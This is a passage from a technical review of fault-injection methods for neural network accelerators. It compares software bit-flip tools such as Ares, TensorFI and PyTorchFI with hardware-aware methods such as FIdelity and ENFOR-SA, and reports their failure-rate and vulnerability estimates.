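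The chip had errors only in its weight memory, not in the inputs, activations or outputs. This is the most favourable case for application-level injection, because a stored weight is the same string of bits in the chip and in the software. Faults in arithmetic or control logic have no direct counterpart in software. A fault inside a multiplier can change several bits of a result, and a control fault can send a correct number to the wrong place. Reagen and colleagues suggest that Ares could imitate arithmetic faults by altering the numbers before and after each multiply-accumulate operation, but the comparison did not test this. Later work on FIdelity addresses the separate problem of deriving such faults from the hardware design.

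Activations stored in the same kind of memory would probably behave similarly, but the chip experiment did not test that either. It also did not include convolutional networks, which account for most of the results below.

### One flipped bit in a fixed-point weight

Ares describes a fixed-point format by its number of integer and fraction bits. Q2.6 has two integer bits and six fraction bits, and Q3.13 has three and thirteen. Assume two's complement, the usual encoding for signed numbers, in which the highest bit counts negatively. The bits of Q2.6 are then worth −2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and those of Q3.13 are worth −4, 2, 1, 1/2 and so on. A weight of 0.25 changes like this:

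| Flipped bit | Q2.6 | Q3.13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest | −1.75 | −3.75 |
| Second highest | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Third highest | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Lowest | 0.2656 | 0.2501 |

Q3.13's extra integer bit doubles the largest possible change. If every bit flips with the same small probability p, the average squared change is p × (2² + 1² + 0.5² + …), or about 5.3p, in Q2.6. In Q3.13 it is p × (4² + 2² + 1² + …), or about 21.3p, four times as much. The seven extra fraction bits add less than 0.0001p.

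In the experiments, a small MNIST network called LeNetFC tolerated a bit error rate ten times higher in Q2.6 than in Q3.13. If the harm depended only on the squared change in a weight, the difference would be a factor of four, so the largest changes may do disproportionate damage. Five of the six networks tested need only two integer bits for their weights, but ResNet50 needs three. A chip that runs all six in one format must therefore use three, which makes the other five networks more vulnerable.

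Bit flips can do even more damage in floating point, because it lacks the limits of a format like Q2.6, where every value stays between −2 and just under 2 even after a flip. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared formats for the weights of VGG16, a large image classifier. Its fixed-point results agreed with those from Ares, and 32-bit floating point tolerated fewer errors. The best format fits its range to the values in each layer separately. An injector that flips bits in floating-point weights can therefore make a network look much more fragile than it would be on a fixed-point chip.

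### Models, layers and kinds of data

All six networks kept their accuracy up to some error rate, beyond which it fell gradually and then quickly. With weights in Q3.13, the highest error rate that did not reduce accuracy ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for LeNetCNN, a small convolutional network for MNIST. Reagen and colleagues conclude that designers should choose error protection and voltage separately for each model.

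Most of this 1,500-fold difference disappears if you count flipped bits instead. VGG16 has about 135 million weights, or 2.2 billion bits in Q3.13, so its harmless rate amounts to about 9 flipped bits. LeNetCNN has about 600,000 weights, and its rate amounts to about 58 flipped bits. The rate is still the right figure for choosing a memory, but it mostly reflects the size of the network.

Layers of the same network differed even more. In CF-VGG, a classifier for CIFAR-10, the highest harmless fault rate differed by a factor of 2,781 between the first dense layer and one block of convolutional layers. Size probably explains only part of this, since all the convolutional layers have just 28 times as many weights as the dense ones.

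The average can also hide wide variation between fault patterns. At an error rate of 10⁻³, 100 random patterns in LeNetCNN produced an average classification error of 12.2%, but the median was only 6.8%. A few patterns did much more damage than the rest, for example by making the network misclassify about half of the classes. A chip with permanently weak cells keeps the same fault pattern, so a manufacturer would need to know how often the most damaging patterns occur.

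Activations were up to 50 times more tolerant of faults than weights in the two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Reagen and colleagues attribute this to convolutional layers reusing each weight, so that a faulty weight affects far more results than a faulty activation. But VGG16 also has nine times as many weights as activations, so the same error rate corrupts many more weights. Weights and activations also use different number formats.

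Huang and colleagues compared a single bit flip in an activation with a single bit flip in a weight, which removes the difference in the number of flips. In the first layer of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, the activation flip left accuracy at 76.49%, while the weight flip lowered it to 76.34%. This fits the reuse explanation, although the difference is only about 15 images in 10,000. Nearly all the neurons in the last layers changed slightly in both cases, so counting affected neurons is a poor way to measure harm.

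### TensorFI copies the network

Ares required changes to the way Keras runs a network. TensorFlow posed a different problem at the time, because it represented a program as a graph of operations that could not be changed once built. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) solves this by making a second graph, in which each operation is a Python version of the original that can also corrupt its own output. The user adds a single line of code, and the original graph stays intact for runs without faults.

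TensorFI works with other machine-learning programs as well as neural networks, and it can inject faults into one type of operation at a time. In a small convolutional network, faults in the operation that picks the winning class changed the answer almost every time, while faults in subtraction or matrix multiplication seldom did. TensorFI models only transient faults in the outputs of operations, so unlike Ares it does not cover damaged weights.

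TensorFI's Python operations are much slower than TensorFlow's own. Chen and colleagues report an average overhead of 77 times, measured against a program with TensorFI already attached. The overhead can be far higher when compared with the unmodified program. For a recurrent network, 50 predictions took 0.097 seconds normally and 145 seconds with injection, about 1,500 times as long. Application-level injection is therefore not always fast. Ares is fast because its faults are tensor operations that run in the same optimised code as the network. An experiment with 10,000 faults in TensorFI still took only three to four hours on average, because the networks were small.

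### Hooks in PyTorch

PyTorch, the framework that many researchers now use, offers an easier way to change activations. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a layer, and injection with one works like this:

1. Before the run, the injector attaches a hook to each layer of interest and stores a list of fault positions.
2. When a layer finishes its computation, PyTorch calls the hook and passes it the output.
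3. The hook overwrites the listed values, for example by flipping a bit in each.
4. PyTorch passes the damaged output to the next layer.

In *PyTorchFI*, Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues considered two alternatives to hooks. Adding a fault layer after every convolution would have meant rebuilding each network, and changing PyTorch's source code would have required separate versions for different processors and constant updates. Hooks avoid both problems. For weights, PyTorchFI changes the stored values before the run, as Ares does.

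In tests on 19 networks, injecting one fault with PyTorchFI changed the run time by less than 10 milliseconds on both CPUs and GPUs. Mahmoud and colleagues also flipped single bits in the activations of six ImageNet networks that used 8-bit integers, and slightly less than 1% of the flips changed the top prediction. They state that PyTorchFI cannot directly capture faults in hardware registers. A user can imitate these faults by flipping bits in one or more activations, but has to know which activations the hardware fault would affect.

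*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, an extension from Intel Labs that makes large campaigns repeatable. The tool generates all the faults in advance and saves them as a matrix. Each column holds one fault, including its layer, its position and the bit to flip. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a network with and without a protective measure, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from using different faults.

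In one example, a single fault per image gave VGG-16 a wrong answer in 11.8% of cases. Ruospo and colleagues found 1.16% for ResNet-20, but their figure covers every bit and includes faults that could have no effect, while the VGG-16 faults were all in exponent bits, where flips do the most damage.

MRFI also uses hooks, but moves the settings into a separate file, where the user can give each layer its own number format, fault positions and type of error. It supports permanent and transient faults in weights and activations. On a graphics card, testing a network took 86.83 seconds without faults and 87.94 seconds with one fault per run.

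When a simulator injects many random faults, choosing their positions can take most of the extra time. According to Huang and colleagues, Ares makes a random decision for every bit. For VGG16, which has about 15 million activations, that means 255 million decisions at 17 bits per activation, although an error rate of 10⁻⁷ flips only about 26 bits. MRFI first draws the number of faults and then picks that many positions. It can draw the number from a Poisson distribution, which works even at low error rates. If the expected number is 0.4, for example, 67% of runs get no fault, 27% get one and the rest get more, whereas rounding down would always give zero.

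Huang and colleagues cite the Ares experiment as evidence that injection into the model can give accurate hardware-level results, but the experiment tested only weight memory, which is too narrow to support that claim. They also compared MRFI with Saca-FI, a simulator that models an accelerator's architecture. On VGG-16 with floating-point numbers, flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the errors in both simulators, and accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of flips grew. This comparison also covers activations, but the paper doesn't quantify the agreement, and the comparison is with another simulator rather than a chip.

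### Maintenance and current use

TensorFI has seen little recent development. Its last code change was in May 2021, according to Good First Issue's *DependableSystemsLab/TensorFI* page. *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a second version, TensorFI 2. That version last changed in March 2022, according to Good First Issue's *DependableSystemsLab/TensorFI2* page. Recent papers such as *RAPID-DNN* (2026) still cite TensorFI as related work, but these citations are not evidence that anyone ran it.

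PyTorchFI is somewhat better maintained. As of February 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *PyTorchFI* page showed a code change in July 2024 and 15 open issues. However, PyPI's *PyTorchFI* page still listed version 0.6.0 as the current release in May 2026, so anyone starting a project should first check that this release works with their version of PyTorch.

The method has stayed in use longer than the individual programs. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) divides injection the same way Ares does, changing stored parameters directly and intercepting computations during the run. Newer injectors such as *GoldenTransformer* (2025) apply the method to language models, but *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that most earlier frameworks are too slow for LLMs.

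Bires and colleagues name Ares, TensorFI, PyTorchFI and MRFI as the software frameworks for this kind of study. Their own campaigns show that injecting many faults can take hours even when each one needs little compute. On an H100, a data-centre graphics card, 34,816 activation faults in DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, took 6 hours and 42 minutes, or about 0.7 seconds per fault. The older sampling method they used for comparison took 111 hours for the first three layers alone.

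## FIdelity: deriving software fault models from the hardware design

Flipping bits in stored weights worked for Ares because the software holds the same bits as the chip's memory. But an accelerator also has hundreds of thousands of flip-flops, the one-bit cells in its registers. They hold inputs, weights and partial results for a few clock cycles while the arithmetic units use them. A flip in a register that holds an input or a weight usually corrupts only some of the outputs that depend on that value, so flipping the same bit in software produces the wrong pattern of errors.

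*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) injects faults in software but uses the chip's design to determine which outputs a faulty register corrupts, and how. It needs only a description of how data moves through the chip and an estimate of how many flip-flops each part contains, not the RTL code.

### The single-bit-flip model

The simpler practice of flipping one bit in one value goes back at least to Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They had no access to any accelerator's RTL code, so they modified a C++ neural-network simulator and matched each line of its code to a hardware component. They flipped one random bit per run, with 3,000 runs for each latch (a small storage element) in the arithmetic units.

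Li and colleagues assumed the chip reads a value in an arithmetic unit only once, so a bit flip there corrupts one operation. They treated buffers separately because the chip reads a buffered value many times. For a 12-layer image classifier on Eyeriss, an accelerator with published design parameters, they calculated 3.9 failures per billion hours from the buffers that hold filter weights and 0.004 from all the latches in the arithmetic units. The buffers are also much larger, so repeated reads explain only part of the difference.

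Earlier work left out control logic on the grounds that the host processor does most of the scheduling. FIdelity disputes this choice, as well as the use of single bit flips to model faults in the registers that feed the arithmetic units. In its test case, Nvidia's open-source accelerator NVDLA, 17% of the flip-flops belong to control logic, and 56% can corrupt more than one output.

### Reuse factor analysis

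The reuse factor of a register is the largest number of a layer's outputs that a one-cycle bit flip in it can corrupt. To find it, the analysis needs four facts about the design:

1. how many cycles the register holds the same value
2. which multipliers or adders use the value in each of those cycles
3. for how many cycles each of these units keeps using it
4. which output each unit is computing at the time

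The analysis goes through all the combinations and lists every output that they reach. The length of the list is the reuse factor.

The NVDLA configuration in the study has 16 multiply-accumulate units working in parallel. In a convolutional layer, all 16 receive the same input but different weights, so they compute the same position in 16 neighbouring output channels. A bit flip in the register that delivers the input corrupts one product in each of the 16 channels. If the flip changes the input from 0.5 to 1.0, an output that multiplies it by 0.2 rises by 0.1, and one that multiplies it by −0.4 falls by 0.2.

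A weight register feeds only one unit, but the unit keeps the weight for 16 cycles while new inputs arrive. A flip can therefore corrupt up to 16 neighbouring outputs in a single channel. If the register holds the weight for all 16 cycles, the number of corrupted outputs ranges from 16 for a flip at the start to one for a flip in the last cycle, with an average of 8.5. A flip in a register that only passes the weight to the next register always corrupts all 16. A flip in a partial-sum register corrupts one output because each partial sum belongs to only one output.

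If the flip happens before the value reaches the on-chip memory, the chip stores the wrong value and uses it everywhere. For inputs and weights, ordinary application-level injection is correct only in this case. As an example, take a layer with 3×3 filters, 256 output channels and 28×28 outputs per channel:

| Fault | Outputs corrupted |
|---|---|
| Input flipped in software, or before the on-chip memory | up to 9 × 256 = 2,304 |
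| Input flipped between the memory and the arithmetic units | 16 |
| Weight flipped in software, or before the on-chip memory | up to 28 × 28 = 784 |
| Weight flipped between the memory and the arithmetic units | 1 to 16 |
| Partial sum flipped | 1 |

Once the list of outputs is known, the software recomputes them with the wrong input or weight. This gives the exact faulty values because NVDLA's data registers hold only numbers that also exist in the software.

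Other designs produce different error patterns. In an Eyeriss-like grid of k×k units, a weight moves from one column of units to the next, and each column computes a different row of the output. A flipped weight can therefore corrupt k outputs, one in each of k consecutive rows.

### Control registers

He and colleagues divide control registers, which have no counterpart among the software's numbers, into local and global ones.

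A local control register, such as the bit that marks a multiplier's result as valid, acts on particular data registers. If the bit flips from valid to invalid, the chip drops the result and uses the next one. If it flips the other way, the chip accepts whatever the multiplier contains. The value is hard to predict without the RTL code, so FIdelity replaces the affected output with a random number.

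Global control registers hold a layer's settings, such as its size or number format, and the counters that step through memory addresses. A fault in one of them can corrupt most of a layer. In the experiments, when about 10% of a layer's outputs were wrong, the network's final answer was correct only about 15% of the time. FIdelity therefore counts any fault in an active global control register as a system failure, without simulating it.

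These are the classes for NVDLA, with their shares of all flip-flops:

| Register | Share | Outputs corrupted | How FIdelity models a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs before the on-chip memory | 2.5% | All that use the value | Bit flip in the input |
| Weights before the on-chip memory | 4.8% | All that use the value | Bit flip in the weight |
| Inputs after the memory | 16.2% | 16 | Bit flip in the input, for these outputs only |
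| Weights after the memory | 21.6% | Up to 16 | Bit flip in the weight, for these outputs only |
| Partial sums and outputs | 37.9% | 1 | Bit flip in the value |
| Local control | 5.7% | 1 | Random value |
| Global control | 11.3% | Many or all | System failure |

### The failure rate

FIdelity's result is a failure rate in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. A failure here is a wrong final answer or a breakdown such as a time-out. The formula is

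FIT = F × N × Σ_r [ T_r × Σ_c s_c · (1 − u_c,r) · (1 − m_c,r) ] / Σ_r T_r

F is the rate of bit flips in a single flip-flop, and N is the number of flip-flops. T_r is the running time of layer r, so slower layers get more weight. For each register class c, s_c is its share of the flip-flops, u_c,r is the probability that a flip-flop in the class is idle during the layer, and m_c,r is the probability that the network masks the fault. FIdelity estimates m by software injection for most classes and sets it to zero for global control.

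*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023), a dissertation that includes the FIdelity work, gives flip-flop counts that total about 665,500. At the study's raw rate of 600 FIT per megabyte, these flip-flops would have about 50 bit flips in a billion hours. Those holding partial sums and outputs make up 48.2% of the total and account for 24 of the flips. If half of them were idle and the network masked 99% of the remaining faults, they would contribute 0.12 FIT. Global control registers make up only 7.3% of the total and account for 3.6 flips, but they would contribute the full 3.6 FIT if they were always active.

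The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 requires fewer than 10 FIT for a self-driving car's entire chipset. NVDLA's flip-flops occupy about 2% of the area, so FIdelity sets their limit at 0.2 FIT. In this example, the global control registers alone would reach 18 times that limit.

The example also shows how much the result depends on the register shares. The dissertation gives global control a share of 7.3%, compared with 11.3% in the original paper, and registers before the on-chip memory a share of 17.8%, compared with 7.3%. But it repeats the paper's failure rate of 9.5 FIT for the object detector YOLO. The paper recommends that designers who have to estimate the shares early in a project try a range of values.

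Li and colleagues use a simpler formula, which multiplies the raw rate by the size of each component and the probability that a fault in it changes the answer, with no separate term for idle hardware. They also use a lower raw rate, 20.5 FIT per megabit compared with 75 in the FIdelity study, so the absolute failure rates in the two papers are not comparable.

### The check against RTL simulation

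To test their fault models, He and colleagues injected 10,000 faults at RTL into each of six layers taken from two image classifiers, YOLO, a translation model and a recurrent network. Of the 60,000 faults, 10,028 had a visible effect, with 9,956 producing wrong outputs in the layer and 72 making the simulation time out. The researchers then applied the corresponding software fault model to each of these cases and compared the results by hand.

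| Register | Faults with an effect | Agreement with RTL |
|---|---|---|
| Datapath | 8,262 | Same outputs and same values in every case |
| Local control | 138 | Right output in every case, but a different value |
| Global control | 1,628 | About 9.5% of faults masked, although the model assumes none |

The exact match in all 8,262 datapath cases is strong evidence for the analysis, because a mistake in it would probably have put errors in the wrong places. The local-control result is weaker evidence. He et al. expect random values to give the right failure rate over a large enough sample, but 138 cases with different values do not show this.

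If the injections were spread evenly over the flip-flops, about 6,800 of the 60,000 hit global control registers, and only 1,628 of these affected the layer. The 9.5% therefore probably refers to faults that disturbed the layer but left the network's final answer correct. Most of the control-register faults that didn't affect the layer may have hit idle registers, which the formula handles separately.

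The test also doesn't check whether FIdelity correctly predicts how often a fault takes effect, which is an important part of the failure rate. Five-sixths of the injected faults had no effect and were left out of the comparison with software, so the test shows only what a fault does once it takes effect. He and colleagues say that checking the failure rate itself against RTL would take more than 100 million CPU hours.

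### Faster than RTL, and 25 times the naive estimate

On the same six layers, FIdelity was more than 10,000 times faster than RTL simulation and 40 to 2,200 times faster than a combination of RTL and software simulation. A 10,000-fold speedup would cut a 25-minute RTL run to 0.15 seconds.

Ordinary software injection is about as fast as FIdelity, so accuracy matters more in choosing between them. He et al. found that flipping single bits in the software's values underestimated NVDLA's failure rate by a factor of up to 25. A designer who relied on that estimate could approve a chip whose failure rate is far above its safety limit.

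Most of this gap could come from the global control registers, which ordinary injection ignores. Suppose that 0.5% of single bit flips in software change the answer, that 11.3% of all hardware faults always cause a failure, and that the rest behave like the software flips. Ignoring idle registers, the total failure rate is then 11.7%, or about 23 times the software-only estimate.

Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for this explanation in *Thales*, which builds on FIdelity to estimate a network's accuracy given one transient fault. For AlexNet, an image classifier, ordinary software injection predicted an accuracy loss of 0.7%, while their method predicted 11.4%. When they assumed that global control registers never fail, nearly all the difference disappeared. The estimated accuracy was then slightly higher than ordinary injection predicts, because a flipped weight register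 reaches fewer outputs than a flipped weight in software.

So the 25-fold underestimate is mainly evidence that fault models should include control logic, and much weaker evidence that single bit flips are too mild a model for data registers. It also compares two software estimates, not a software estimate with a measured failure rate. Tonetto and colleagues later found that software injection overestimated a systolic array's vulnerability.

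Tyagi and colleagues assign zero accuracy to faults in global control, reasoning that these usually crash the accelerator. In FIdelity's RTL runs, however, only 72 of the 1,628 effective global-control faults caused a time-out, and the rest let the layer finish with wrong outputs. This matters for safety because a car's computer can detect a time-out and restart, but may act on a wrong output without noticing.

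### What exhaustive RTL injection costs

To check their own method, Tyagi and colleagues injected every possible single-bit fault into one synthetic 7×7 convolution layer with random inputs, running on a systolic array with 32×32 units. Covering every bit of every flip-flop in every clock cycle took 2.629 billion RTL injections. They report that this took 900 × 240 CPU hours, which is 216,000 hours, or about 25 years on one processor. Each injection averaged only about 0.3 seconds, so the total was high because of the number of faults.

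Even software is too slow to try every fault in a large network. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, has about 3.5 billion possible software faults, and at one second each they would take 111 years. Sampling is therefore necessary, but drawing weights and activations with equal probability gives a biased picture, since some stay in the hardware much longer than others. For a weight, the method of Tyagi and colleagues estimates the chance of being hit as

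layer's share of the running time × weight registers' share of the flip-flops ÷ number of weights in the layer

If a layer takes 10% of the running time, weight registers make up 30% of the flip-flops, and the layer has 1,000 weights, each weight receives 0.003% of all faults. With a million weights, each would receive a thousandth as many. In YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer is about 60 times more likely to be hit than one in the twelfth.

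These probabilities matched the RTL results closely, with a correlation of 0.9998. The software estimate of accuracy also depended on how much of the hardware was assumed to be idle. For a small classifier called CifarNet, RTL injection gave an accuracy of 93.1% after a fault. The software estimate was 92.4% when the researchers used the measured utilization of 26%, but 89.0% when they assumed that every flip-flop was always in use. FIdelity's failure rate also relies on an estimate of idle hardware, so an error in that estimate could distort the failure rate.

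### 46 million injections

FIdelity was fast enough for He and colleagues to run 46 million injections on five networks: Inception, ResNet50 and MobileNet for image classification, YOLO for object detection and a Transformer for translation. They tested the image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point numbers and with 16-bit and 8-bit integers.

Without protection, every network far exceeded the limit of 0.2 FIT. YOLO reached 9.5 FIT when a change of more than 10% in its precision score counted as a failure. Global control registers contributed the most to the failure rates, but the image classifiers stayed above 0.2 FIT even with perfect protection for those registers, so protecting control logic alone would not be enough.

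Floating-point networks failed more often than integer ones in most cases, in line with the MRFI results on number formats. When a fault corrupted a single output of a floating-point classifier, it changed the final answer less than 4% of the time if the error was 100 or less, and more than 45% of the time if it was larger. Among the integer networks, the 8-bit ones generally did worse than the 16-bit ones. FIdelity suggests that when both formats cover a similar range, an error of the same size has more effect on the less precise network.

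For YOLO and the Transformer, the contribution from data and local control registers also depended heavily on whether a failure was defined as a 10% or a 20% change in the quality score. A failure rate for such networks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criterion was used.

### The retrospective on the single-bit model

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) look back on their 2017 study and the work that followed, and collect estimates of how often a transient fault reaches a network's output. The numerical estimates range from 0.09% to 1.6%, and the authors conclude that convolutional networks are naturally highly resilient. They also stress that a single fault can still cause a safety violation, which they say researchers had doubted before the 2017 study.

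The low percentages need the same caution as other software results. Most come from flipping a bit in a neuron's output, which leaves out faults in global control registers. The studies also used different fault models and number formats. The retrospective lists FIdelity among the follow-up work but does not address that paper's criticism of the single-bit model.

The retrospective also describes BinFI, a later tool that needs fewer injections to find the critical bits. In many network operations, a larger error does at least as much harm as a smaller one. If flipping one bit changes the answer, flipping a higher bit probably will too, so BinFI can use binary search to find the lowest critical bit. For a 32-bit number, this takes about five tests instead of 32. Li and colleagues report that BinFI finds 99.56% of the critical bits. The search covers the bits within a value, so it complements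 reuse factor analysis, which determines where the faulty value ends up.

The retrospective reports a 260-fold difference in vulnerability between two 32-bit formats, which it calls floating-point. The original 2017 paper reports a 240-fold difference and describes the formats as fixed-point, which fits their bit layouts. As in the Ares experiments, the format with more integer bits was more vulnerable.

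### Regular designs and single faults

Reuse factor analysis depends on a regular flow of data, where the hardware design determines which outputs use each register's value. Most accelerators for convolutional networks and Transformers work this way. Tyagi and colleagues point out that graph networks and 3D point cloud networks lack uniform reuse, so their method, which assumes it, does not apply to them. FIdelity's analysis would also be much harder for these networks, because the affected outputs could depend on the input data.

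He and colleagues validated FIdelity only on NVDLA, and Tonetto and colleagues object that this provides little evidence about systolic arrays. The Thales experiments provide some indirect support. They used FIdelity's fault models on a systolic array and came within 1.6% of the RTL accuracy for two networks, but they covered only 20 images and compared average accuracy, not individual faults. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline* (2025) also supports FIdelity's underlying idea, because its RTL injections on a systolic array showed that data reuse was one of the two main hardware factors that made a fault more likely to spread.

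The original FIdelity study covers transient faults in a single register. The dissertation by He extends the framework to network training, with more than 2.9 million experiments on transient and permanent faults. It also covers combinations of bit flips. If one flip corrupts 16 outputs and another corrupts a different output in the same layer, the software can apply both faults and get 17 wrong outputs. Flips that affect each other are harder to model because that requires knowing which pipeline stage each register belongs to and how the stages connect, the kind of hardware detail that FIdelity otherwise avoids.

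## ENFOR-SA: simulating only the faulty tile in hardware detail

FIdelity works out which outputs a faulty register corrupts, but for some control registers it fills in random values. A cross-layer simulator avoids this by running the part of the computation that contains the fault in a hardware model and the rest in ordinary software. ENFOR-SA (Tonetto et al.), a fault injector for systolic arrays, takes this approach. A transient fault occurs during one small block of one matrix multiplication, so ENFOR-SA simulates only that block at register-transfer level (RTL).

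### How a systolic array multiplies

The hardware model comes from *Gemmini*, an open-source accelerator generator (Genc, Kim and colleagues, 2019). Each multiply-accumulate unit in its array is called a processing element (PE). ENFOR-SA's experiments use the output-stationary mode, in which each PE keeps the running total of one output. Weights enter from the left and activations from the top. Each row and column starts one cycle after the previous one, so that matching weights and activations reach each PE together.

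Take a 2×2 array that multiplies the weights (1, 2; 3, 4) by the activations (5, 6; 7, 8). The running totals develop like this:

| Cycle | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | 1×6 = 6 | 3×5 = 15 | |
| 3 | 19 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 3×6 = 18 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 43 | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

Suppose a bit flip turns the weight 1 into 9 on its way from the top-left PE to the top-right one. The top-left PE has already used the correct value, so its total is still 19, but the top-right PE computes 9×6 + 2×8 = 70 instead of 22. If the flip happens one PE earlier, the top-left total is also wrong. Changing the same weight in PyTorch would affect every output in the layer that uses it.

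### One tile in hardware, the rest in PyTorch

ENFOR-SA needs some preparation, but only once for each array design. Gemmini generates a complete chip with a processor core, caches and memories. ENFOR-SA extracts the grid of PEs, called the mesh, and adds small adapters that feed it data in the right order. Verilator, an open-source simulator, then translates the mesh's RTL description into C++. Each injection works like this:

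1. PyTorch runs the network until it reaches the target layer, where a hook takes over.
2. The hook rewrites the layer's convolution as a matrix multiplication and selects one tile, a block of the result small enough for the array.
3. ENFOR-SA sends the activations and weights for this tile to the simulated mesh.
4. The mesh multiplies them cycle by cycle, and at a random moment ENFOR-SA flips one bit in one PE's register.
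5. ENFOR-SA copies the mesh's results into the layer's output.
6. PyTorch runs the remaining layers, and ENFOR-SA compares the top prediction with the fault-free one.

For vision transformers, which have few or no convolutions, ENFOR-SA targets matrix multiplications in the attention blocks and the final classification layer.

ENFOR-SA's bit flips rely on the order in which Verilator updates registers. In hardware, all registers in a chain update at once, but a C++ program has to update them one after another. Verilator therefore starts at the end of the chain, so that each register copies its neighbour's old value before the neighbour changes. To corrupt the third register, ENFOR-SA flips a bit in the second just before the update. The third register copies the wrong value, and the second then receives its correct new value from the first, so the fault appears only in the third.

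HDFIT, the tool Tonetto and colleagues used for comparison, instead adds injection code to every assignment in the hardware description. An 8×8 mesh has 632 assignments, and the added code runs in every cycle even though only one signal is faulty. Simulating one cycle of this mesh took 1.189 microseconds in HDFIT and 0.403 microseconds in ENFOR-SA.

To check ENFOR-SA's method, the researchers ran both tools on the same random matrices with the same faults, and the outputs were identical. This confirms that the shortcut flips the right bits, but it doesn't test whether the isolated mesh behaves exactly like the mesh inside a complete chip, because both tools simulated only the mesh.

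### A control bit travels down a column

Besides its data registers, each PE has two control bits. The "valid" bit signals that new data has arrived. If a fault clears this bit, the PE skips a multiplication, so its total is missing one product.

A fault in the "propagate" bit can do more damage. The bit is 1 while the array loads starting values or moves finished results out, when each PE passes its total to the PE below. During multiplication the bit must stay at 0. If a fault sets it to 1, the PE replaces its total with the one from above. The PE then passes the wrong bit down, so the next PE does the same one cycle later.

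Consider a column of four PEs with a fault in the second one. To keep the numbers simple, the table leaves out the products that the PEs add in the meantime:

| PE | Before the fault | One cycle later | Two cycles later | Three cycles later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | −12 | **40** | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | **40** | 40 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **40** |

One flipped bit has corrupted three outputs. In an 8×8 array, a fault in the top row can corrupt eight outputs, while a fault in the bottom row can corrupt only one. This explains why Tonetto and colleagues found the upper rows more critical. A designer who can protect only some PEs should start with the top row. Injection into PyTorch tensors cannot reveal this difference, because the tensors contain no propagate bit and no rows of PEs.

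### Simulation speed

To measure the gain from leaving out the rest of the chip, Tonetto and colleagues timed the first convolutional layer of ResNet50. All three simulations in the table are at RTL:

| Array | Full chip | Mesh in HDFIT | Mesh in ENFOR-SA | ENFOR-SA's gain over the full chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 6 h 21 min | 31.4 s | 19.8 s | 1,156 times |
| 8×8 | 1 h 16 min | 10.6 s | 5.86 s | 785 times |
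| 16×16 | 28 min 55 s | 9.51 s | 3.75 s | 463 times |
| 32×32 | 29 min 24 s | 17.2 s | 7.35 s | 240 times |
| 64×64 | 57 min 46 s | 32.7 s | 17.4 s | 199 times |

The average gain is 569-fold. The gain shrinks for larger arrays because the mesh then makes up more of the chip, so leaving out the rest saves proportionally less.

These times are for the whole layer, but an injection needs to simulate only one tile. The layer has 64 channels of 112×112 outputs, or 12,544 tiles of 8×8, so a single tile should take roughly half a millisecond. That is short compared with running the rest of the network, which is why campaigns with ENFOR-SA took only 6% longer on average than software-only injection. The ResNet50 campaign took 7 hours instead of 6.64.

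The largest slowdown was 14.7%, for the small MobileNetV2. The convolutional networks ran on a 96-core server processor because their 8-bit versions did not support graphics cards. If the software ran faster, the hardware simulation would take a larger share of the time. But the two transformers ran on a graphics card, and their campaigns slowed by only about 3.5%.

### Two vulnerability factors

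The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) of a hardware component is the probability that a transient fault in it affects the program's result. The program vulnerability factor (PVF) is the corresponding probability for a fault that has already reached a value the software can access. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, also use a hardware vulnerability factor (HVF), the share of hardware faults that get that far. As a first approximation,

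AVF ≈ HVF × PVF

If 20% of register faults reach the software and 3% of those change the answer, the AVF is 0.6%. The approximation fails when hardware faults produce errors unlike those the software injector creates, such as a column of wrong outputs instead of one flipped bit.

Tonetto and colleagues estimated the PVF and AVF of ten networks by injecting nearly 42 million faults, using 640 ImageNet images and an 8×8 array. They counted a fault as critical if it changed the network's top prediction. They flipped bits in PyTorch tensors to estimate the PVF and in the simulated array's registers to estimate the AVF.

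| Network | PVF (software only) | AVF (RTL) | PVF ÷ AVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2.11% | 0.60% | 3.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.76% | 0.29% | 2.6 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |
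| Mean | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

On average, software injection overestimated the vulnerability about fivefold. The two transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S, raise this average a lot, because their PVF is nearly 11 times their AVF, compared with 2.9 times for the eight convolutional networks taken together. So no single correction factor would turn a software result into a hardware one.

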